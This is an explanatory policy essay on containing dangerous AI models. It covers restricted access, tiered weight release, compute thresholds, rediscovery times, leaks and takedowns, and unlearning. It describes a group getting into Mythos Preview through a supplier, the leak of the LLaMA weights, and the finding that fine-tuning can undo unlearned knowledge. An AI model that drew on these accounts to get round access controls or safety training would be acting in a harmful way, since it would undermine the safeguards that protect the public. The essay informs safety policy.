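Restricted access failed on its first day. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was with the help of this connection and details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Its source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

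The group still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its report. If this account is right, Anthropic either did not notice the intruders or failed to keep them out. Better checks on customers would not have helped much, because the group came in through a supplier.

The risk also grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. The true figures are unknown, but a programme that eventually admits hundreds of thousands of users will probably have some leaks.

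Anthropic has since tightened its requirements. Organisations in the two higher tiers must confirm that they carry out background checks, use devices they control and protect their accounts against fake login pages. These rules cannot prevent every leak, but a leak of access does less damage than a leak of weights. As far as the reports show, the April group could only use the model, so Anthropic could shut the group out once it knew how they got in. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept the model permanently and passed it on.

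### Tiered release of weights

Restricted access does not serve researchers who need to look inside a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel therefore propose several levels of release instead of a single choice between open and closed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues suggest that a developer should choose the level according to how dangerous the model is and how well the developer can demonstrate its safety:

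- Most models could remain open to everyone.
- If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it.
- Other researchers could experiment with such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

The second level follows the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data to approved researchers on condition that they keep it secure. Researchers could study a model's inner workings in detail, but every download would create another copy that someone could steal or leak. A sandbox is safer, although its operator has to pay for the computers and decide which experiments to allow. A sandbox that let researchers read and change the numbers inside the model without copying them would meet many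 scientific needs, but it wouldn't suit a hospital that wants to own its system.

Someone also has to set the thresholds. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes giving much of this work to national AI safety institutes, together with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. At present each developer uses its own standard. The paper describes how OpenAI, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, trained it to do harmful things and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

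Countries therefore need to agree on the tiers. If one developer puts a model in the second tier and another releases an equally dangerous one to everyone, the first developer's caution mostly affects its own users. Özcan and colleagues hope that the safety institutes will develop common standards, but they acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities and that formal international standards take a long time to write.

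### Antitrust protection in return for open models

American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation without being prosecuted for collusion. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes granting this protection to laboratories that commit in return to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

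The proposal is partly a response to Chinese competition. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 per cent. The Manhattan Institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. With regular releases, many companies could run the same American model and compete on price, while the laboratories kept their newest models closed.

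The released models would have to be better than their Chinese competitors, safe enough to publish, and far enough behind the laboratories' best models to avoid revealing valuable secrets. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of suitable models may be narrow. It also cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking and similar tasks. An American model that beats them will therefore be close to the frontier in dangerous abilities.

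Evaluators might then have to fail a model that the government and thousands of companies are waiting for. A fixed schedule helps businesses plan, but it would make it harder for evaluators to do so. The bargain also works only if the laboratories want antitrust protection enough to give up some of their advantage.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Restricted access and tiered release govern what happens to a model after training, while hardware controls could prevent some groups from training a dangerous model.

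Unlike ideas, chips are physical objects that a government can count. Frontier training requires thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs many of the most advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A government with influence over these companies can ask who bought the chips and restrict further sales. It would have to watch many thousands of researchers to control ideas in the same way.

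Hardware controls also interfere less with science. A researcher can publish a theory or test it on a small computer without permission, and only large projects come under scrutiny. This is the main attraction for people who fear both dangerous AI and government control of research.

Counting chips doesn't reveal what their owners do with them, though. The same cluster can train a weather model or a system for finding software flaws, so inspectors may need to know what the chips are being used for as well as how many there are. Developers can also rent chips in another country. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so hardware controls depend on developers keeping dangerous weights secure.

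### A limit that covers less each year

The greatest weakness of hardware controls is that better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model with a given ability. If a task takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C / r^t

Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations today, and the government inspects every training run of that size or larger. If efficiency improves threefold each year, training the same system in two years will take only a ninth as many operations, about 1.1 × 10^25, so a developer could do it without an inspection.

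Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving vary widely. In defending MIRI's treaty, Scher and colleagues use a figure of about threefold a year, while Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how many of Nvidia's H100 chips a developer would need to finish the training in 90 days if each chip ran constantly at its rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Real training runs need more chips because they never reach that speed.

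| Years from now | Operations at 3-fold improvement a year | H100 chips | Operations at 60-fold improvement a year | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 12,900 | 10^26 | 12,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4,300 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 210 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,400 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 480 | 4.6 × 10^20 | Fewer than 1 |

At 2025 prices, the chips for the first run would cost about $400 million. Two years later they would cost about $45 million at the slower rate and just over $100,000 at the faster one. A sixtyfold yearly improvement seems implausible for three years in a row, because one chip could then train the system in less than a week. But even one year at that rate would let many more groups afford to train it.

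Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A developer can save computation by improving the model's design, using better data, or distilling a stronger model. An estimate that includes all three will be higher than one that covers only design. Developers who are catching up can use the outputs of the model they want to match, which the first developer could not do, so the computation they need may fall especially fast.

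Running a model has become cheaper too, judging by Anthropic's prices. By November 2026 Mythos 5.2, a newer and stronger model than Mythos Preview, cost $8 per million input tokens, less than a third of the price set in April. Prices are weak evidence of efficiency, because a company may also cut them to attract customers or because it has more chips.

If a government lowered its limit every year to keep up, even at the slower rate it would within about three years have to inspect users of a few hundred chips, including many ordinary businesses and universities.

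Supporters of hardware controls can reply that a fixed limit still covers the most powerful new systems. The leading developers benefit from better methods too, and they usually use the saved computation to train more capable models instead of shrinking their training runs. Inspectors would therefore see each dangerous ability when it first appeared, and lose track of it only later, as versions that need less computation spread. With a limit of 10^25 operations, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would remain covered for just over two years at the slower rate, but less than seven months at the faster one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

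## How soon others discover what one developer withholds

Anthropic estimated that rivals would match Mythos within six to twelve months, which would also limit what its restrictions could achieve by themselves. A developer that withholds a model or a technique gains only the time until somebody else produces the same thing. If that takes just a few weeks, the developer has given up the benefits of openness for a very short delay.

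### Why more rivals mean a shorter delay

Suppose each rival would need 24 months on average to find a withheld result. Suppose also that the rivals work independently and that each one's chance of success in any month stays the same however long it has been looking. With n rivals, the average wait until the first succeeds is 24/n months, and the chance that none has succeeded after t months is e^(−nt/24).

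| Rivals | Average wait for the first rediscovery | Chance that nobody has found it after 6 months | Chance after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 78% | 61% |
| 4 | 6 months | 37% | 14% |
| 12 | 2 months | 5% | 0.2% |

These figures are for the first rediscovery. Any particular rival still needs 24 months on average, so a careless one among the twelve will have the result after two months only if it is the first to rediscover it or if the first one passes it on.

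Real developers tend to try the same ideas at the same time and overlook the same ones, so their discoveries are not independent. If the twelve rivals formed three groups of four whose members always succeeded together, the average wait would be eight months instead of two, but four rivals would then have the result at once.

Staff moving between developers shortens the wait, mostly when there are few rivals. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance each month that somebody who knows the secret leaves for a competitor. With one rival, the average wait falls from 24 months to about 16. With twelve rivals, the wait hardly changes, because one of them will probably find the result before anyone resigns.

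The rate of discovery can also jump when rivals learn that something is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and a second runner did it less than seven weeks later. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work, however well the United States guarded the details. If an announcement makes each of four rivals three times as quick, the first to succeed will take two months on average instead of six. A company that wants to protect a technique may therefore have to hide its success as well as its method, which is difficult if it also wants to sell the product.

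### Discoveries made more than once

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They thought that once a society has the knowledge an invention builds on, someone is likely to make it.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that many discoveries look unique only because one scientist published first and the others gave up. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries. In about a fifth of them the discoverers were no more than a year apart, but in about a third they were at least ten years apart.

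A developer can't use these lists to estimate how likely others are to find a particular result. The lists overstate how often discoveries are repeated because they omit any that only one person made, including secret results that nobody found again. They also miss some likely rediscoveries, since people who were close to a result could no longer find it independently once they had read it in print. The compilers also had to decide how similar two findings must be to count as the same.

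The most useful evidence on containment would be a large set of results that their discoverers hid, with the date someone else found each one. Few such cases are on record, and some of them come from cryptography.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a secret report that in principle they did not need to share one. The recipient could give everybody a key for locking messages and keep the key for unlocking them secret. Neither Ellis nor his colleagues knew of a mathematical method that would do this.

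In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His method relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. A year later a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

American academics then made all three discoveries without knowing about the British work.

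| Discovery | At GCHQ | Outside | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key, in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, published November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| A practical method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, published November 1976 | About 2 years |

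Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also worked out a less efficient way to agree on a key in 1974. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, so for two decades anyone listing multiple discoveries would have left out the agency's work.

Very few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and none of them knew that GCHQ had succeeded. AI has far more researchers, who watch each other's products closely, so a comparable AI secret would probably last less than two to seven years. The case also suggests how much publication speeds up the next step. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had read Diffie and Hellman's paper and found a practical method about five months after it appeared. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's solution because nobody with the right training saw the problem before Cocks.

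The delay can vary widely even within one field. By 1974, the IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for American government and business, knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The team kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same method around 1990, about sixteen years later.

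### Copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Most teams that have matched a withheld AI model knew far more about it than the American academics knew about GCHQ's work. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the weights of the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released larger versions in stages.

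In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own copy of the largest version. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the students wanted to show that publishing only part of the work was futile, because a malicious group could easily do the same as they had. OpenAI released the full model in November.

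OpenAI had already described the method, so the students needed only similar training text, existing code and enough computing power. The six months they took are good evidence that withholding weights achieves little when the method is public and training is cheap, but they are a poor guide to how long the method would have stayed secret if OpenAI had published nothing.

GPT-3 was much more expensive to copy. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but withheld the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies by Ben Cottier, reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful reproduction of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

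| Estimate | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid less partly because chips had improved and partly because other researchers had since published methods and software for training large models. Most groups still lacked the money or expertise to train one. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that, in the first two years, every publicly known model of this kind had come from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one.

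DeepMind and Google already had the necessary chips, data and engineers, but according to Rethink Priorities, they had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably such models would improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up its imitators more than anything else, including donated computing power and free software. OpenAI could have kept more technical details secret and still given its strongest competitors the information they most needed.

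Cottier also considered what would have happened without the GPT-3 paper and an earlier one on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and computing power. He estimated that somebody else would have discovered the laws or built a model with GPT-3's abilities within about six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to eighteen months. This is one researcher's judgement. It is also not directly comparable with the seven months DeepMind actually took, because a team that discovered only the scaling laws would still have had to build the model.

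A rival may also make the same discovery and not announce it. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before it published its paper on the model in December 2021. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and he thinks the delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

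### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, but gave few details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests. Moonshot announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same day.

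Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took ten times as many operations as training R1, but it calls its figure for o1 speculative. DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained its method, so other developers no longer had to work out the method themselves.

At least one of OpenAI's competitors reproduced the technique within four months of the preview. Epoch AI reported hearsay that Anthropic did so within about two weeks. But OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the secret may have lasted much longer, counting from its discovery. DeepSeek also knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved. If the American accusations of distillation are right, DeepSeek may have benefited from OpenAI's own models too.

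Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months, before DeepMind had published its paper. The team knew the general design, but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Their system scored about 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. In this case the general design was enough to build a good imitation, though the missing details probably account for part of the difference.

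A company with only an outline still has to run its own experiments, though. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would not need to if they could copy what the leading laboratories had learned.

### Rivals of Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole multi-step attack on a simulated computer network by themselves. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks, after Mythos Preview. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one company's models.

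OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, since training and testing such a model takes much longer than sixteen days. The two companies must have been working towards similar abilities at the same time. Anthropic's decision to limit access could not have stopped OpenAI, whatever its effect on others. The companies may have discovered different techniques, because two models can become good at hacking in different ways.

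Developers of open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The simulation has no defenders who respond, so a real network could be harder to attack.

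CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, they found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the American leaders. The test measured how far each model could get in exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages.

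In August Z.ai claimed that its next model, GLM-5.3, rivalled the top American models in cybersecurity, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But an independent measurement in October, reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

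Mythos Preview was therefore about two weeks ahead of one well-funded competitor and probably more than four months ahead of models that anyone can download. Only the longer lead matters for an attacker who needs a model without its developer's safeguards.

### Measured lags

Several organisations now measure how far one group of developers trails another.

| Measurement | Who trails whom | Lag |
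|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models behind the best models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 6 to 7 months |
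| Epoch AI, general ability since 2023 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

In an estimate published in May, Epoch AI combined many tests into a single score. For each day of the year so far, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it had even a modest chance of being the stronger of the two, given the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

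Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them with the public tests in mind. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the comparison cannot include models without enough published results.

AISI used 70 short hacking tasks as well as its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI didn't try very hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

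Models with equal scores may not be equally useful either. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work despite the attention it got, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic to do. According to the AI research newsletter Interconnects, standard tests also usually give every model the same simple tools, although developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones.

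### Why a lag is not the life of a secret

The current lag of four to seven months between releases of equally good models can differ from the time a technique stays secret. Suppose a laboratory discovers a technique in January and in September releases a model that uses it. A rival makes the same discovery in March, has to wait for chips, and releases an equally good model the following January. The measured lag is four months, although the technique was exclusive for only two.

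Now suppose the rival never discovers the technique. It distils the first laboratory's model instead, and by January it reaches the same score with different methods. The lag in scores is again four months, but the technique is still secret after a year.

A lag in scores combines the time needed to discover a method with the time needed to obtain chips, train a model and prepare it for release. Epoch AI notes that a rival could understand a new model's methods on the day of its release and still need three months for its own training run. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the two companies could trail it for a long time even if they knew all of its methods.

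Most published estimates of the lag are also backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present position. The two periods are the same only if the laggard keeps improving at the pace the leader did. A government that wants to know how long defenders have to prepare needs an estimate of the second period.

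The difference is largest after a sudden advance. In July, GLM-5.2 matched models from just before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether future open models would make the same jump. A developer deciding whether to withhold a technique knows even less, because nobody has measured how long rivals take to discover a technique they have never heard of.

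### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers who want to publish a risky result often argue that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose one of the twelve rivals from the start of this section is careless. If the other eleven withhold the result, the careless one will need 24 months on average to discover it. If three of them would publish as soon as they succeeded, it will have the result after six months on average, and if all eleven would, after two. In that last case, every laboratory could truthfully say that its own silence would gain only two months, even though silence by all of them would gain 24.

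Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a malicious group's own ability to make the discovery should count in the decision to publish, because researchers cannot change it by agreeing to keep quiet. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who is in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea is most useful to experts who had nearly found it, code to people who could not have written it from the paper, and model weights to people who could not afford to train the model.

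This distinction applies to the Brown students' argument about GPT-2. Their release made a difference to people who lacked the money or skill to train their own copy, even though the students were right that a malicious group with $50,000 and some skill could have done so. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that some governments that spread disinformation could probably do the research themselves, but that this is no reason to ignore everyone who could not.

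Their rule works best where a field can adopt a common policy, for instance through its journals and conferences. It is less useful to a laboratory that knows its competitors will ignore the rule. If three rivals will publish whatever happens, the first laboratory's silence gains six months on average, whatever principle it adopts for itself. That may still be worthwhile, but the laboratory should not plan as though it had two years.

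Competition for credit makes shared restraint harder, because a researcher who delays publication may lose the recognition to someone who does not. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, suggests that laboratories store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Researchers could later prove that they had been first, much as Anthropic can with the hashes it published for unpatched software flaws. If several laboratories kept such records and compared them, they would also learn how often they had found the same thing, and how far apart in time.

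## Whether released information can be deleted

If a laboratory publishes information that the rest of the field wanted to withhold, or a thief leaks it, people who still favour containment have to try to delete it. Deletion can mean three things. A developer may want to remove every copy of a file, or to make a trained model lose knowledge it has already absorbed. A government may want a skill to die out, so that nobody alive knows how to build a particular technology even if old papers about it survive.

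Completing one task does not complete the others. Even if a company deleted every copy of a leaked training program, engineers who had read it would still remember how it worked.

### Where the copies go

Software often spreads through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Anyone can copy a public project there to their own account as a fork, which stays linked to the original, or download it to their own computer, where nobody else can see the copy. Some people post duplicates, called mirrors, on other sites, and public archives collect some software automatically. These copies have different owners, and only some owners will respond to a deletion request.

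| Copy | Who can remove it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own page | The developer | Nothing |
| Mirrors and forks on a large website | The website, after a complaint | Users can object or upload the file again |
| Archives and foreign websites | Each operator | Different laws, and operators who refuse |
| File-sharing networks | Every person who shares the file | There is no central computer to switch off |
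| Private downloads | Each holder | Nobody knows who all the holders are |
| A rewritten version | Its maker or its host | The law may not treat it as a copy |

A deletion campaign has to succeed almost everywhere, because one surviving copy can replace all the others. If 1,000 people hold a file and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it when asked, ten copies survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 23,000.

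Large files spread more slowly, which gives the owner of a big model slightly more time. At 100 megabits per second, a fairly ordinary home connection, a 60-megabyte program takes about five seconds to download. A model with 65 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes nearly three hours, and a terabyte takes most of a day. The extra time doesn't help an owner who takes a day to notice the mistake.

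### The LLaMA weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. Someone then leaked the weights by posting a torrent, a small file that lets people download a larger one from each other's computers, on the discussion site 4chan. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, published in Computing, dates the leak to 3 March, a week after Meta began receiving requests. Within a day, people had proposed adding download links for the leaked weights to Meta's own GitHub page.

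Meta did not deny that LLaMA had leaked. In a statement in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company defended sharing the model with researchers and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". By then, 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face did so. Two weeks later Meta sent GitHub a complaint about a project called llama-dl, asserting that all or most of the project's forks infringed Meta's rights in the same way (Meta, 2023). Because of this claim, GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 projects. But llama-dl was a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made them less convenient to get but did not delete them.

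GitHub also restored the directions after the project's owner filed a counternotice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. A counternotice is a formal objection that obliges an American website to restore material unless the complainant sues. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, relaying a Business Insider report, adds that Meta did not appear to have taken further legal action. By July 2023 Meta had less reason to, because it had released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

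In a letter quoted in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators wrote that Meta seemed to have done minimal vetting of applicants, and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak. There is no reliable count of how many people downloaded the weights, so we can't tell how many copies the takedowns prevented.

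A developer that withdraws a model within hours may still be too late to stop it from spreading. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM 2, realised they had skipped a required test for toxic output, and withdrew it after a few hours. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

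### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets Claude write and run software on a user's computer. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held nearly 2,000 files of code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly noticed it, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub and begun to analyze it.

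The leak contained no model weights and, according to Anthropic, no customer data or passwords. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Fortune (2026) reports that a similar mistake in February 2025 exposed the code of an early version of Claude Code, and that Anthropic then withdrew the software and took the public code down.

In 2026, Anthropic used the same legal route as Meta, but its complaint initially covered far too many projects. GitHub disabled about 8,100 of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeated a Wall Street Journal report that described them as copies and adaptations of the leaked code. Many were instead forks of a public Claude Code project that Anthropic keeps on GitHub and allows people to fork. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that within hours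 Anthropic narrowed its request to one project and 96 forks, about 1 per cent of the original number.

By then, the developer Sigrid Jin had already used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. The result, Claw-Code, gained about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online a month after the leak.

Claw-Code's makers say it contains none of Anthropic's proprietary code, but Jenkins points out that no court has tested this claim. Copyright protects how a program is written but generally not the ideas behind it. Companies that want to imitate a program without infringing copyright have therefore often used two teams, one to study the original and describe what it does, and another to write new code from that description. It is unclear whether asking an AI system to rewrite a leaked program achieves the same separation. Anthropic's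 own copyright claim may also be weak, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code, and American courts have refused copyright to works created entirely by machines.

If one programmer with an AI tool can produce a working substitute overnight, a takedown aimed at exact copies will miss much of what the owner wanted to protect. It also cannot remove what competitors learned from reading the code. According to Axios, the leak exposed dozens of seemingly finished features that Anthropic had not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away. Rivals can plan similar features even after deleting the files.

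### What a takedown can still achieve

Takedowns mostly affect people who care about the law or who do not want the information very much. A company with customers and investors has good reason to avoid building a product on stolen weights, because the owner could sue. A curious student may give up when the first few links fail. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to be deterred by a possible lawsuit or a few broken links, so a takedown protects the owner's business better than it prevents someone from building a hostile system.

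Complaints can at least reach many copies quickly. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 copyright notices affected 47,288 projects, about 18 per notice. This reach also makes mistakes more harmful, since website operators usually act before a court has looked at the claim. Anthropic could correct its error within hours, but a small developer whose work is removed because of somebody else's dispute may have to wait longer.

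A short delay is most useful when the owner can make the leaked information worthless in the meantime. A company that leaks a password can change it, and a software maker can repair a flaw before many people learn to exploit it. Commercial secrets also lose value as products change, so a leaked copy of Claude Code will be out of date after enough updates. But a model that can help somebody attack a power grid remains just as capable after its developer releases a better one, and it becomes less dangerous only if the grid's defences improve.

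### Removing knowledge from a trained model

A developer may also try to delete something a model has learned while keeping the model. This is harder than deleting a record from a database, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, and the same weights contribute to many answers.

The surest method is to train a new model without the unwanted material, but that costs as much as the original training run. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute. The developer prepares one collection of text that the model should forget and another that it should still handle well, then trains the model a little further. A simple version looks for weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

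L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The number λ sets how much forgetting matters compared with keeping other abilities. The training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and is meant to preserve its other abilities. Developers have to limit the second term, or the model may become useless at everything. Other methods disrupt the calculations inside the model when a forbidden subject comes up.

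Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, because it trains the model only to change its output. The model can stop answering correctly while its weights still encode much of the knowledge, and further training can often make that knowledge accessible again. This matters less if the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders cannot train the model unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

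Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data before training begins, so the model never learns from it. Anyone who later wants the model to have the knowledge must find suitable material and teach the subject almost from the beginning. Casper and colleagues favour this approach partly because models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from enormous amounts of text, and that knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards.

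### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep a language model ignorant of subjects related to biological weapons, and whether the model would stay ignorant when somebody tried to teach it those subjects. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on unfiltered or filtered versions of the same kind of data.

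The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing words from a list of specialised terms, which is fast but catches a lot of ordinary biology. In the second, a small language model classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. This check was slower, but running it only on flagged documents kept the total computation low.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, so that they could evaluate the method without publishing instructions for a weapon. The filtered models scored close to chance. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by the existing methods that developers apply after training.

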